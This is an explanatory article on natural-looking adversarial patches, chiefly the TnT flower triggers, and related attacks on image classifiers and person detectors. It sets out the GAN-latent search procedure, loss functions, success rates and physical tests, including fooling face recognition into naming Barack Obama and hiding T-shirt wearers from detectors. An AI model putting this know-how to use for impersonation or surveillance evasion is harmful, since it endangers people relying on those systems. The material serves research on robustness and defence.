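# Why it is hard to defend image classifiers against natural-object universal triggers, and what remains open

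## What a natural-object trigger is

A natural-object trigger is an image of an ordinary-looking thing, such as a flower, that changes an image classifier's output when it appears in the scene. A trigger is universal if it works on almost any scene, not only on the photograph an attacker made it for. The main examples are the triggers called TnTs in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, which Doan, Xue and colleagues released in 2021 and revised in 2022.

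One of their tests attacked a face-recognition network for public figures. The researchers chose Barack Obama as the target, computed a picture of a flower that would make the network give that answer, and printed it at 300 dots per inch. A person then posed with the flower in front of an iPhone camera, indoors and outdoors and in different light. In the published frames, the network identified this person as Barack Obama with 91% to 98% confidence. A human observer would see someone with a flower. Nobody had altered the network, and the flower did not have to hide the face. In the digital version of the test, it filled a fifth of the picture, in the lower right-hand corner.

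### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier turns pixels into probabilities. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier, a neural network, processes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one probability for each class, and networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, so a scene with a banana and a flower still gets a single label.

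To set the network's weights, the training software uses a loss function to compare the network's output with the correct label. The loss is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The software then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same method to change the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. The gradient then shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the network towards a mistake.

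Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives the formula in two versions:

- x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), which moves the image x away from its true label y;
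- x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)), which moves it towards a label t that the attacker has picked.

In the best-known example, a change too faint to notice makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that the method favors speed over quality, and that many small steps along the gradient give better results than one large step.

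Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such faint changes can matter using a linear classifier, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by ε·m·n. The rise therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs and an ε of 0.007, the value in the panda example, the total rises by about a thousand times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

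The altered image is an adversarial example by the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the term there as any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify, and also mentions a "trigger object" that looks innocuous to people. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines it more strictly, requiring both that the network classify x′ wrongly and that the distance between x′ and x be small. A flower that fills a fifth of the picture is too large a change to meet the second condition.

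### From faint patterns to flowers

An attacker who uses the panda method has to start again for every new image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one faint pattern can work on most images. The algorithm builds the pattern by going through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the network's answer for a photograph, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then trims the pattern to keep it within the permitted strength. A single pattern that moved no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250, changed the answer for 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed for one network also worked on others, though less well. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, and the pattern covers every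 pixel, so it suits someone who can edit image files better than someone who can only put things in front of a camera.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of the image, that an attacker optimises to make a network err. Theirs replaces part of the picture outright, and they looked for the patch p that maximises

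E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and ŷ is the answer the attacker wants. The E stands for an average over many random images, locations and transformations. A patch that scores well on this average cannot depend on any particular background or viewing angle, so the attacker can print it once and use it in scenes nobody has photographed yet. In their demonstration, a network called a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked far less well.

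An adversarial patch with no constraint on its appearance is called a noisy patch. To a person, it looks like garish, swirling noise, though the target class may still be visible in it. Brown and colleagues also tried disguising patches, for example as a tie-dye peace sign, and the disguised patches kept much of the effect. In an earlier attack on face recognition, the attackers disguised the pattern as printed eyeglass frames, but they had to fit it to one wearer's face.

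Research on Trojans had meanwhile produced triggers that looked ordinary. A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden response to a trigger, planted by tampering with a network's training or weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one ready-made. They built a recogniser for US traffic signs and added to its training data pictures of signs with a small sticker and a false label. One of the stickers showed a flower, and the trained network classified 93.7% of stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs. On signs without a sticker, its average accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, so a customer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong.

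An attacker who plants a Trojan can choose any object as the trigger, because the network is trained to respond to it. But this requires access to the training process, and the planted response leaves a trace in the network that an inspector could find. An adversarial patch doesn't require that access, because it exploits what Gu and colleagues call "bugs in non-malicious models". However, those bugs, rather than the attacker, determine what the patch looks like.

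TnTs fall between the two. They look like Trojan triggers but work against a network that nobody has tampered with. The attacker has somewhat less freedom than a Trojan's owner, though. The attacker can choose a kind of object, such as flowers, but must then search computer-generated pictures of flowers for one that the network happens to respond to.

TnTs are thus a special case of the naturalistic patch, an adversarial patch that has to look like a real object or picture. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes such patches as designed to blend into real surroundings, so that people have trouble telling them from the harmless parts of a scene. Once in view, a patch and a Trojan trigger have much the same effect, since in both cases one region of the picture decides the answer, whatever the rest contains. *SentiNet* (2018), a paper on detecting such attacks, calls both "localized universal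 attacks". Some defences designed for Trojans may therefore also work against TnTs, provided they examine the incoming image. Defences that search the network for signs of tampering will not work, because a TnT attack leaves the network unchanged.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who acts only after training and cannot change the training data or the weights. The attacker controls a single region of the scene, typically 10% to 20% of the image. Preparing the attack takes only some labelled pictures for the task and a graphics processor.

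In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. This is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify as a way to test a system against the worst case. Doan and colleagues add that an attacker without access may be able to reverse-engineer a copy of the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals but can often submit images and see the network's outputs. The black-box attacker in the TnT paper doesn't need to do this, and instead takes a trigger found on one network and tries it on another that does the same job. The paper tests this transfer only for untargeted attacks.

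An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular answer, as with the flower and Barack Obama. Tramèr and colleagues note that people who propose attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while those who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones, so each side takes on the more demanding task.

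An attacker can know the network without knowing its defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define it strictly in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker starts once the defence is completely specified, uses everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker may attack again. Defenders who test their own work may not try hard enough. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, though nearly all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers.

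### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the classifier makes the error the attacker intended. For untargeted attacks, where any error counts as a success, this rate needs a baseline because classifiers also get some images wrong without an attack. On the TnT paper's sample of 100 ImageNet photographs, the ordinary error rate was 22%.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Under a targeted attack, robust accuracy can be lower than 100% minus the success rate, because the trigger may also send images to wrong labels other than the attacker's. If a trigger sends 60 out of 100 images to the attacker's label and another 30 to other wrong labels, the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 10%.

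Certified accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of images for which there is a mathematical proof that the network answers correctly under every attack within stated limits, such as any pattern in a region of a given size. Robust accuracy can be too high, because a better attack may later lower it. No attack within the limits can lower certified accuracy, but it can be too low, because the network may withstand more than anyone can prove.

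Much of the research on naturalistic patches concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find in an image and label it. The attacker usually wants to stop the detector from finding a person. Researchers score detectors by average precision (AP), which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and a successful attack lowers AP. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) discusses TnTs alongside such an attack because both use a pretrained image generator to look natural, but the two attacks have different goals. A defence that restores a detector's AP makes hidden people detectable again, but this is not direct evidence that it would stop a flower from controlling a classifier's output.

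### The claim

Doan and colleagues conclude that making a network robust against TnTs is "non-trivial and challenging", and that a general defence appears to be an open problem. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still used the phrase "open problem" for the wider task of building models that resist attacks after training and remain accurate.

The TnT paper gives two reasons why these triggers are hard to defend against. The first is that existing defences did poorly in its tests. Two networks trained to withstand patches classified fewer than 14% of images correctly under TnTs, and the best provable defence could certify only 3.52% of images against a patch covering a tenth of the picture. The second is an argument that training a network on correctly labelled pictures containing flower TnTs might protect it against flower TnTs, but may not protect it against TnTs made from other objects. The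 researchers trained their image generator on 945 unlabelled flower pictures from a web search, and an attacker could collect pictures of another object just as easily.

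## How the triggers are found and how well they work

Even an accurate classifier gets some ordinary, unaltered photographs wrong. Doan and colleagues reasoned that some natural-looking pictures, small enough to serve as a patch, should therefore make a network more likely to misclassify almost any scene they are added to. There are far too many natural-looking pictures to search, so they searched only the flowers that an image generator could produce.

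### A generator of flowers

The generator is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into a picture G(z). The discriminator D gives each picture a score, and its training pushes the scores of real pictures up and those of generated pictures down. The generator's training pushes the scores of generated pictures up, so they come to resemble the real ones. Doan and colleagues used a version called the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, in which the discriminator minimises

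E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + γ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²].

Here x is a real picture, x̂ is a mixture of a real picture and a generated one, and γ sets the weight of the last term. This term controls how steeply the scores change as the picture changes, which makes training more stable.

The researchers trained the GAN on their 945 flower pictures with ready-made software. Their z had 128 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. After training, the GAN turns a z drawn this way into a picture of a flower, and a small change to z gives a slightly different flower.

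### From a random flower to a trigger

The search for a targeted trigger then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random z and generate a picture of a flower, δ = G(z).
2. Separate the flower from its background. This gives a mask m, which is 1 where there is flower and 0 everywhere else.
3. Stamp the flower on the lower right-hand corner of a batch of labelled photographs.
4. Run the classifier on the batch, count how many photographs get the attacker's label, and compute a loss.
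5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and move each of the 128 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Go back to the generator with the new z, for 20 rounds in all. If the flower fools enough of the batch, test it on a larger set of photographs and keep it if it passes there too. Otherwise draw a new z and start again.

The stamping step uses the equation

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

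where x is the photograph, x′ is the attacked image, and ⊙ means that the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph x | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Generated picture δ | 255 | 200 | 210 | 220 |
| Mask m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked image x′ | 50 | 200 | 210 | 220 |

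Pixel 1 of the generated picture is white background, so the mask is 0 and the photograph shows through: 1 · 50 + 0 · 255 = 50. In pixel 2 the mask is 1, so the flower replaces the photograph: 0 · 60 + 1 · 200 = 200. The mask is always either 0 or 1, so the flower is opaque, like a real object in front of the scene.

The loss has two parts:

L = ℓ(x′, y_target) − λ · ℓ(x′, y_source).

Each ℓ is a cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. The first part is small when the attacker's label gets a high probability. The second part is subtracted, so it lowers L when the true label gets a low probability, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 1 and a photograph of a dog, with a random flower in the corner, gets 70% for "dog" and 1% for the target "pineapple". The loss is then 4.61 − 0.36 = 4.25. If a better flower changes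 these probabilities to 2% for "dog" and 90% for "pineapple", the loss falls to 0.11 − 3.91 = −3.80. The first part alone would define the attacker's goal, but Doan and colleagues added the second because it makes the search converge faster.

### Why the result still looks like a flower

Step 5 has the same form as the fast gradient sign method, but it changes z, and the generator then produces the pixels. An attacker who adjusts the pixels of a 128-by-128 colour picture directly has 49,152 numbers to change, and almost every combination of them looks like noise. The TnT search changes only 128 numbers, which pass through a generator with fixed weights, trained to draw flowers. The search also stays close to its starting point, because twenty steps of 0.01 can move each number by at most 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, so the final z is still typical. This suggests that the random restarts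 also contribute a good deal to the search, though the paper does not report how many a trigger usually takes.

A variant of the attack confirms that the natural look comes from the fixed generator. When Doan and colleagues drew z at random and optimized the generator's weights instead, they got noisy patches. These patches were also much stronger. At only 2% of the picture, they produced the target label with at least 90% confidence in 72.9% of trials, averaged over 14 target classes, compared with 28.3% for LaVAN, a noisy patch of the same size that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg introduced in 2018.

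### Success rates on ImageNet

The researchers searched for each ImageNet trigger with 100 photographs and then tried it on larger sets, including all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They report four triggers in this way:

| Target class | Network | 100 photographs | 1,000 photographs | 50,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Artichoke | Inception-V3 | 94% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
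| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

These targeted success rates are almost as high on the large set as on the small one, so the triggers do not depend on the photographs used to find them.

It is less clear how freely an attacker can choose the target. The researchers say they picked target classes at random, but three of these four are parts of plants, which a flower might resemble more than it does a lorry. Results on other tasks ease this doubt somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, a flower caused 90.1% of the pictures to be classified as "car". On the face-recognition network, five flowers produced the answer "Barack Obama" in 86% to 97% of cases.

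The TnT search stamps the flower in a single corner, but the trigger it finds also works in other positions. Doan and colleagues moved the conch trigger to nine positions, and on the 50,000 photographs it succeeded between 91.8% of the time (at the left edge) and 96.5% (in the upper right-hand corner). Noisy patches can be sensitive to position, and LaVAN's success could drop sharply after a small shift. Doan and colleagues suggest that moving the flower helps the attack because it then covers the main object in some pictures. That fits their 100-photograph sample, where the original corner had the joint lowest score, but not the full set. In the full set, the flower succeeded 94.6% of the time in the centre, where it is most likely to cover the object, and 95.1% in the original corner.

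### Ordinary flowers and patches of colour

An object that fills a fifth of the picture could cause mistakes simply by hiding something important. The network might also have a general weakness for flowers, in which case any flower would do. To test both explanations, Doan and colleagues took 256 plain colour patches and 256 ordinary flowers from the generator's training pictures, and stamped them in the lower right-hand corner at about 20% of the image. They counted every wrong answer as a success:

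| Task | Errors without a patch | With colour patches | With ordinary flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 photographs | 22.0% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 photographs | 21.1% | 24.9% | 30.5% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 5.3% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3.2% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 21.7% |

On ImageNet, an ordinary flower adds 3 to 9 percentage points of error. Covering part of the image does more harm on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, where the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. A TnT still does far more harm, and 95.8% of the traffic signs with one got a wrong label. The comparison also favours the ordinary patches, because any wrong label counts as a success for them, while the ImageNet triggers had to produce one particular label. Neither explanation can account for success rates above 90%.

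A few unusually effective flowers could have gone unnoticed among the 256 in this test. Doan and colleagues infer from the small standard deviations, about 0.3 points for flowers on the 100 photographs, that no single flower did much better than the others. But each flower's score on 100 photographs is a whole number of per cent, and whole numbers that average 24.6 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48. The published figure therefore probably describes the variation between averages rather than between flowers.

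### Transfer to other networks

All these attacks used the gradients of the network under attack. For the black-box test, Doan and colleagues took triggers found on each of six ImageNet networks and tried them on the other five. They used 100 photographs and counted any wrong answer as a success. The triggers succeeded 80% to 99% of the time on the network they came from. Their success rates on the other networks ranged from 36% to 80% and averaged 57%.

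Part of that 57% would have occurred without an attack. SqueezeNet, the weakest of the six networks, gets about 42% of ordinary photographs wrong, so a success rate of 64% to 80% against it overstates the attack's effect. A trigger found on SqueezeNet caused errors on 36% of the photographs when tested on WideResNet50. Ordinary flowers caused errors on 25% in the control test on 100 photographs. The trigger found on WideResNet50, the most accurate of the six, worked best and fooled the other networks 63% to 78% of the time.

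Doan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which includes the TnT work, suggests that the triggers may exploit limitations of the training data shared by all six networks, rather than a flaw in one network. A more accurate network has probably learned more from the data, so a trigger that fools it should fool others too. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only six networks, all convolutional and trained on the same photographs. Doan also concludes that any network trained on the same data will be vulnerable, but the untargeted results do not establish that. They also leave open whether an attacker could choose the answer an unknown network gives.

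### Printed flowers and human judges

Printing changes colours and loses detail, and a camera adds further distortion. Doan and colleagues did nothing to compensate for this, yet they report that more than 90% of the frames in their videos got the target label. Besides the flower that produced "Barack Obama", they printed flowers for ImageNet classes and show examples that the network classified as "cock", "pomegranate" and "vase" with 83% to 97% confidence. The videos vary the distance, angle and light, but the paper gives no separate success rates for these conditions, so it is unclear how far away or how steeply tilted a printed trigger can be before it fails.

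The researchers ran two surveys, with 250 participants each, to test whether the triggers look natural. In one, participants saw nine patches in random order and marked those that looked natural. The three TnTs got 90% of the possible votes, compared with 12% for three patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues and 0.4% for three LaVAN patches. In the other survey, which mixed three TnTs with three real flower pictures, the TnTs got 89.6% and the real flowers 97.2%.

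People in these surveys judged pictures in isolation, not as objects in a scene. A convincing flower may still look odd on a stop sign, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers will not fit every setting. A TnT is also harder to fit into a scene because it must cover at least about 10% of the image to work well. Above that size, it is about as effective as a noisy patch from Brown and colleagues, so the main disadvantage of the natural look is that the trigger must be larger.

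The researchers also tried only flowers as trigger objects, and the ImageNet networks they tested were convolutional designs from the 2010s. None was a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into tiles and relates them to one another.

### GAN patches for object detectors

Around the same time, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used the idea for a different goal, hiding people from detectors. Later work calls their patches GNAP. A detector gives each candidate box a probability that it contains an object and a probability that this object is a person. The GNAP search multiplies the two, finds the highest product in each image, and adjusts z to lower the average of these highest products over a batch. A second loss term keeps neighbouring pixels similar so the patch looks smooth.

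Hu and colleagues downloaded BigGAN, a generator that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and set it to draw dogs. To keep the dogs realistic, they clipped every number in z to the range from −τ to τ. Their default τ was 50, a very loose limit, since a number drawn from the generator's normal distribution rarely exceeds 3. The GNAP search can therefore move much further from its starting point than the TnT search can.

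A GNAP patch lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv4-tiny to 8.7%, counting the detector's output on unaltered pictures as 100%. A plain grey patch lowered it only to 64.7%. Hu and colleagues also printed the GNAP patch on a T-shirt. The detector found the wearer in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors, and always found a second person standing beside the wearer in an ordinary shirt.

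Hu and colleagues consider a trade-off between naturalness and strength inevitable. A detector trained on large collections of photographs learns to ignore most natural variation, so a more natural-looking patch has fewer weaknesses to exploit. When ten people ranked five of the patches by naturalness, the less natural ones were stronger. The researchers also tried to make a patch that would withstand rotation, creases, blur and partial covering all at once, but the detector's AP stayed at 60%, hardly better for the attacker than a grey square. They suspect that the latent space of the GAN they searched was too limited to contain such a patch.

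An attacker can also search a GAN without gradients. *Patch of Invisibility*, for instance, is a black-box attack on detectors, so it needs no access to their internals.

### Diffusion models

GAN training is unstable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of picture. Diffusion models now dominate image generation. During training, a neural network learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures, so that the noise can be removed. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A text prompt can steer what the picture shows.

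Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to make patches against person detectors. Their method, DM-NAP, generates a first patch from a prompt such as "dog" or "car" and then refines it in repeated cycles. Each cycle adds noise to the patch up to about the halfway level, removes the noise in three steps under the same prompt, and pastes the result on pictures of people. It then updates the patch using the detector's gradient, passed back through the three denoising steps. The noise gives the search more directions to try, and the denoising pulls each new version back towards a plausible picture. Too little noise produced patches that resembled those from a GAN, while too much weakened the gradient until it no longer steered the patch towards fooling the detector.

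The prompt was essential to making the patch look natural. Without it, a patch reduced AP on YOLOv4-tiny to 8.2%, about the same as the 8.5% for a patch with the prompt "dog". Lin and colleagues also tested a generated picture before any search, a check missing from the TnT paper. Across nine detectors, average AP was 66% with this picture and 73% with random noise. A patch optimised against all nine lowered the average to 32%, so most of the effect comes from the search rather than from the generator's style.

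In a survey of 114 people, DM-NAP patches got 69% of the possible votes for naturalness, GNAP patches 14% and real pictures almost 100%. But in earlier surveys by Hu and colleagues, with 24 people each, the GNAP examples scored between 63% and 75%. Such scores depend heavily on the pictures shown and on how the researchers explain "natural", so the 90% for TnTs cannot be compared with the 69% for DM-NAP. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. When people saw a GNAP and a DM-NAP patch side by side, they chose the DM-NAP patch as more natural 81% of the time.

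DM-NAP patches were also slightly stronger than GNAP patches against the detector used in the search, for all six detectors that both papers tested. They were no better at transferring to other detectors. The GNAP patch in the comparison left an average AP of 37% over the nine detectors, and every DM-NAP patch made with a single detector left a higher average. Only the DM-NAP patch optimised against all nine left a lower one.

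### What newer generators have changed

Several groups have since made patches with diffusion models. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports more natural patches with competitive strength, and a survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), describes patches that imitate brand logos or T-shirt prints. These methods attack object detectors. They generally keep the diffusion model frozen, as Doan and colleagues did with their GAN.

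Better generators have not removed the trade-off. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still lists the naturalness of its patches as a limitation. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, write that combining a natural look with a strong attack "remains challenging". They add that a patch covers only a small part of the body and easily loses its effect when the camera moves. Their own method uses no image generator. It covers a T-shirt and trousers with a camouflage pattern of small tiles, and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. In digital tests, the pattern hid the wearer from a range of detectors 86% of the time on average.

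Research on classifiers has gone in other directions. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a diffusion model to attack ImageNet classifiers with natural-looking pictures, but each is a complete image, not an object an attacker could carry from one scene to the next. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses patches and argues that no earlier method had combined a chosen target, a realistic look and an attack on an unknown network. TnTs are consistent with that claim, since their targeted results all come from networks the attacker knows.

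The closest recent counterpart to the Obama test is *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), which attacks systems that recognise faces or match people across cameras. One of its methods takes a picture's latent representation in a pretrained diffusion model, adds a change optimised to fool the system, and decodes the result into a patch. The diffusion model is left unchanged to preserve realism. With a pretrained model of this kind, a TnT attacker would not need to collect 945 pictures and train a generator, and could use a text prompt to replace the flower with almost any object. Based on the results on detectors, such triggers would probably look better than TnTs, but those results don't show whether the triggers would control a classifier's answer as reliably.

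## Why an ordinary-looking object can decide the network's answer

An ordinary flower in the corner of a photograph seldom changes a network's answer, but a TnT of the same size nearly always does. People see a flower in both cases, so the TnT must contain something that the network responds to and people overlook. A widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples in general is that networks rely on predictive features, which are patterns that occur with a certain label in the training data, whether or not people notice them. An attacker can then make the network output that label by adding the pattern to an image of something else.

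### Features that predict labels

Training pushes a network towards correct labels, and nothing in the process favours the patterns that people use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this observation into a theory. They consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

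E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the attacker picks the worst change δ from a set Δ of permitted changes. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can wipe out or reverse its link with the label.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show tennis balls (y = +1) and half show dogs (y = −1). Let f be +1 if the picture contains a round, fuzzy, yellow-green area and −1 if it doesn't. If f matches y in 95% of each half, then E[y · f(x)] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Faint changes to the pixels will hardly affect this value. But an attacker who can add a ball to any scene, or cover one up, can make f wrong every time, which lowers the value to −1. Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, the set of changes the attacker can make. Ilyas and colleagues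 studied faint changes, but the definition also covers an attacker who can place a flower in the scene, and many more features are non-robust against that attacker.

To show that networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, altered each one faintly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, and used that as its new label. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When the new labels were picked at random, the network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all the cats might be labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would then get normal pictures wrong, yet this one still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned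 this from the faint changes, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures.

The theory also explains why attacks transfer. Networks that train on similar data learn many of the same features, so an attack on one often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed for the original network. This fits the suggestion in Doan's thesis that TnTs transfer because the networks share training data.

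Later tests have confirmed the main experiment but narrowed the theory. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also looked for attacks that use no feature of the data, which Ilyas and colleagues had conceded were possible. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If an attack also changes the output of these four, it has probably altered something that all of them learned from the data. If it doesn't, it exploits a flaw specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

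Bugs were common only among very faint attacks. When no pixel could change by more than 3 on a scale of 255, about 40% of successful attacks shifted the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At a limit of 8, only 0.2% did. Bugs were also fragile. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, 86% of the images made to exploit them returned to their original label, while 95% of ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label. TnTs behave more like the ordinary attacks, because they work in nine positions, still work when printed and transfer to some extent to other networks. This is only an analogy, since Crawford and colleagues tested faint changes to tiny pictures, not patches.

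Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether a network learns anything about the world from non-robust features. They made pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features and used them for four kinds of training, three of which need no labels. They calculated each result as a percentage of what the same training achieved on unaltered pictures, and used the lowest of the four percentages. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the normal performance and non-robust features 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they kept 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, rather like a backdoor pattern. The finding does little to help defend a classifier trained with labels, because the shortcuts work in that kind of training.

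The shortcuts may still be related to what people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this account, a TnT would be a flower whose colours or texture contain a fragment of what the network has learned to classify as a pineapple. That would explain why a search can find a few flowers that strongly affect the network's answer even though most have no effect.

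### Ordinary pictures as triggers

If the explanation is right, photographs of real objects should sometimes change the answer of a normally trained network. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples, without success rates. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes "deer" more likely. In both, the object belongs to the class the network names or is part of something that does.

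In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used a pretrained GAN to make patches for ImageNet classifiers, as Doan and colleagues did, but they changed the numbers inside its layers as well as its input. Their patches covered a sixteenth of the picture. They could add terms to the loss to push a patch to look realistic and to resemble something other than the target class. They printed ten of these patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, and the network's average confidence in the target class was 31%.

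They then used the patches to find real objects that might fool the network. The patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured balls, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee, and was now 97% confident that it showed a fly. The researchers selected this example. They tried up to ten natural pictures for such an attack, and illustrated it with the six scenes out of 50 where the insertion had the greatest effect.

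Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search, which gives a better idea of how common such triggers are. Their program works in four steps:

1. Make ten artificial patches that turn one class into another.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network, and record the activity in its second-to-last layer.
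3. Pick the 300 natural pictures whose activity is most similar to that of an artificial patch, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs, at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers tried to change the network's label to each of the five classes it most often confuses with the correct one. Of the 50,000 natural pictures selected, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time. Some of the associations are easy to describe. For example, a cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, and a small child makes it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle.

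Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related classes, such as "street sign" and "fire engine". Only one of the 1,000 natural pictures selected worked at least half the time, although most of the artificial patches did. Casper and colleagues knew of no earlier attack with pasted photographs that worked regardless of class.

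A real object can thus switch the network's answer between two labels that it already confuses, but rarely forces an unrelated one. A TnT looks natural, yet it can force an unrelated label in almost any scene. This difference probably arises because Casper and colleagues had to choose from existing photographs, while the TnT search can adjust a flower step by step until the network's answer changes. They also looked for pictures that work on one class at a time, so they could have missed a universal trigger among the 265,457.

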